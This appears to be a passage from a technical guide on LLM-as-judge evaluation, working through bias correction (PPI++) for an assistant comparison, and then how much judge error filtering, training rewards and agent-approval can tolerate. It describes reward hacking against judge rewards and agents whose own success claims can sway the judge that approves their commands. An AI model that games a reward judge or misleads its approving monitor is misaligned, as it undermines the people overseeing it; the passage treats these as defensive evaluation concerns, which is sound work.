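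On the 2,000 remaining questions, the chat judge picks the new assistant 46.0% of the time and the decision model picks it 56.8% of the time. For the correction, $q_1$ is now the share of pairs on which a judge picks the new assistant when people do, and $q_0$ is the same share for the current assistant. For the decision model, these are 0.90 and 0.70:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.568 + 0.70 - 1}{0.90 + 0.70 - 1} = 0.447$$

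The interval has to include the uncertainty in both error rates. Without the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues add, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\hat\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\hat\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}} = 0.038$$

with $n$ = 2,000, $m_0$ = 220 and $m_1$ = 180. The 95% interval is therefore 44.7% plus or minus 7.4 points.

This is wider than the interval from the 400 human labels alone, which is 45.0% plus or minus 4.9 points. The correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the fact that people preferred the current assistant. A method called PPI++, which Fiedler also examines, uses both kinds of information. It starts from the human result and adjusts it by how much the judge's verdicts differ between the two sets of questions:

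$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{human}} + \lambda(p_{\text{rest}} - p_{\text{labeled}})$$

The weight $\lambda$ is larger when the judge agrees more closely with people. Here it is 0.58 for the chat judge and 0.50 for the decision model.

| Estimated win rate of the new assistant (95% interval) | Chat judge | Decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 46.0% (43.8–48.2) | 56.8% (54.6–59.0) |
| Corrected with the error rates | 44.3% (38.4–50.2) | 44.7% (37.3–52.1) |
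| Combined with the human labels (PPI++) | 44.7% (40.9–48.5) | 44.9% (40.8–49.0) |

The team would have released the worse assistant if it had relied on the decision model's raw verdicts. After correction with PPI++, both judges' estimates favor the current assistant, and both confidence intervals exclude 50%.

The team then checks how much bias would reverse this conclusion. If the assistants were equally good, the judge's raw win rate would be $\frac{1}{2}(1 + q_1 - q_0)$. The chat judge's 46.0% would fit a tie only if the judge were 8 points more accurate when the current assistant is better than when the new one is. The measured difference is zero, plus or minus 7 points, so a tie is unlikely, but the 8 points needed are only just outside that range. The decision model's 56.8% would fit a tie if its bias toward the new assistant were 13.6 points. Its measured bias is 20 points, plus or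 minus 7.5, so a tie is possible. The conclusion therefore depends more on the human labels when the decision model is the judge.

Correcting with old error rates would have moved the estimate further from the truth. Suppose that when the team compared two unrelated assistants last year, the decision model was right 80% of the time, whichever assistant's answer was better. Using those rates would raise the new assistant's win rate from 56.8% to 61.3%.

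For this one comparison, the team should choose the chat judge. It costs about $34 for 4,800 judgments, while the decision model costs 20 cents, but the decision model would need about 75 more human labels, at a cost of $150, to reach the same precision. The decision model becomes attractive if the team judges millions of answers from the same two assistants and keeps labeling fresh samples to check that the error rates haven't changed.

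### How much error each use can tolerate

A judge can make many mistakes and still rank systems correctly if those mistakes affect all the systems equally. The acceptable bias depends on the gap between the systems, so a fixed limit is a poor guide. Yang and colleagues consider a judge objective if it identifies the clearly better answer at least 80% of the time and its self-preference is at most 8 points in either direction. Only three of the 20 models they tested passed. But a bias of 8 points could reverse a ranking in which the systems differ by 3. A ranking is ready to publish when the interval for the gap between the systems, calculated with error rates measured separately for each system, excludes zero.

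**Filtering data.** A filter keeps or rejects each item, so an error can remove a good item permanently. In the résumé study, the researchers simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. Each pool contained five human-written résumés and five versions of the same résumés with summaries written by the judge, and the judge selected four of the ten. Candidates whose résumés had the judge's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. Repeated filtering compounds the effect. If a filter keeps 60% of the items from one source and 40% from an equally good one, three rounds leave more than three items from the first source for each one from the second. The developer should compare how often equally good items from different sources pass, and check a random sample of the rejected ones.

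Using a judge **as a training reward** requires stricter testing, because training pushes the model toward answers that the judge overrates. Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the answer the judge scores highest out of N, has the same problem. If 2% of a model's answers contain a feature that the judge always prefers, a single answer has a 2% chance of containing it, but the best of 64 has a 73% chance. Because a low error rate on ordinary answers is not enough, the developer has to test the judge on answers the model produces during training, and stop training if the reward keeps rising while human ratings don't. The judge that supplied the reward should not also provide the final evaluation.

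**Approving an agent's work** leaves the least room for error, because one wrong approval can let the agent delete a database. The agent also writes much of what the judge reads, so the deference result that the support team could set aside is critical in this case. The developer should remove the agent's claims of success where possible and test the judge with false ones. The developer should also set a maximum acceptable rate of wrong approvals, separate from overall accuracy. Even if a judge blocks all 3,000 harmful commands in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of wrong approvals is about 1 in 1,000, and that limit applies only to commands like those tested.

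A developer can use the judge's estimate of the probability of harm to decide which commands to send to a person. Suppose blocking a safe command costs $1 and running a harmful one costs $10,000. The judge should approve a command only if the chance of harm is below about 1 in 10,000. Checking that the judge's probabilities are accurate at that level would take tens of thousands of labeled commands. Until the developer has that evidence, commands that can do serious damage need a human decision or a technical limit, such as a backup or restricted permissions, that works even when the judge is wrong.
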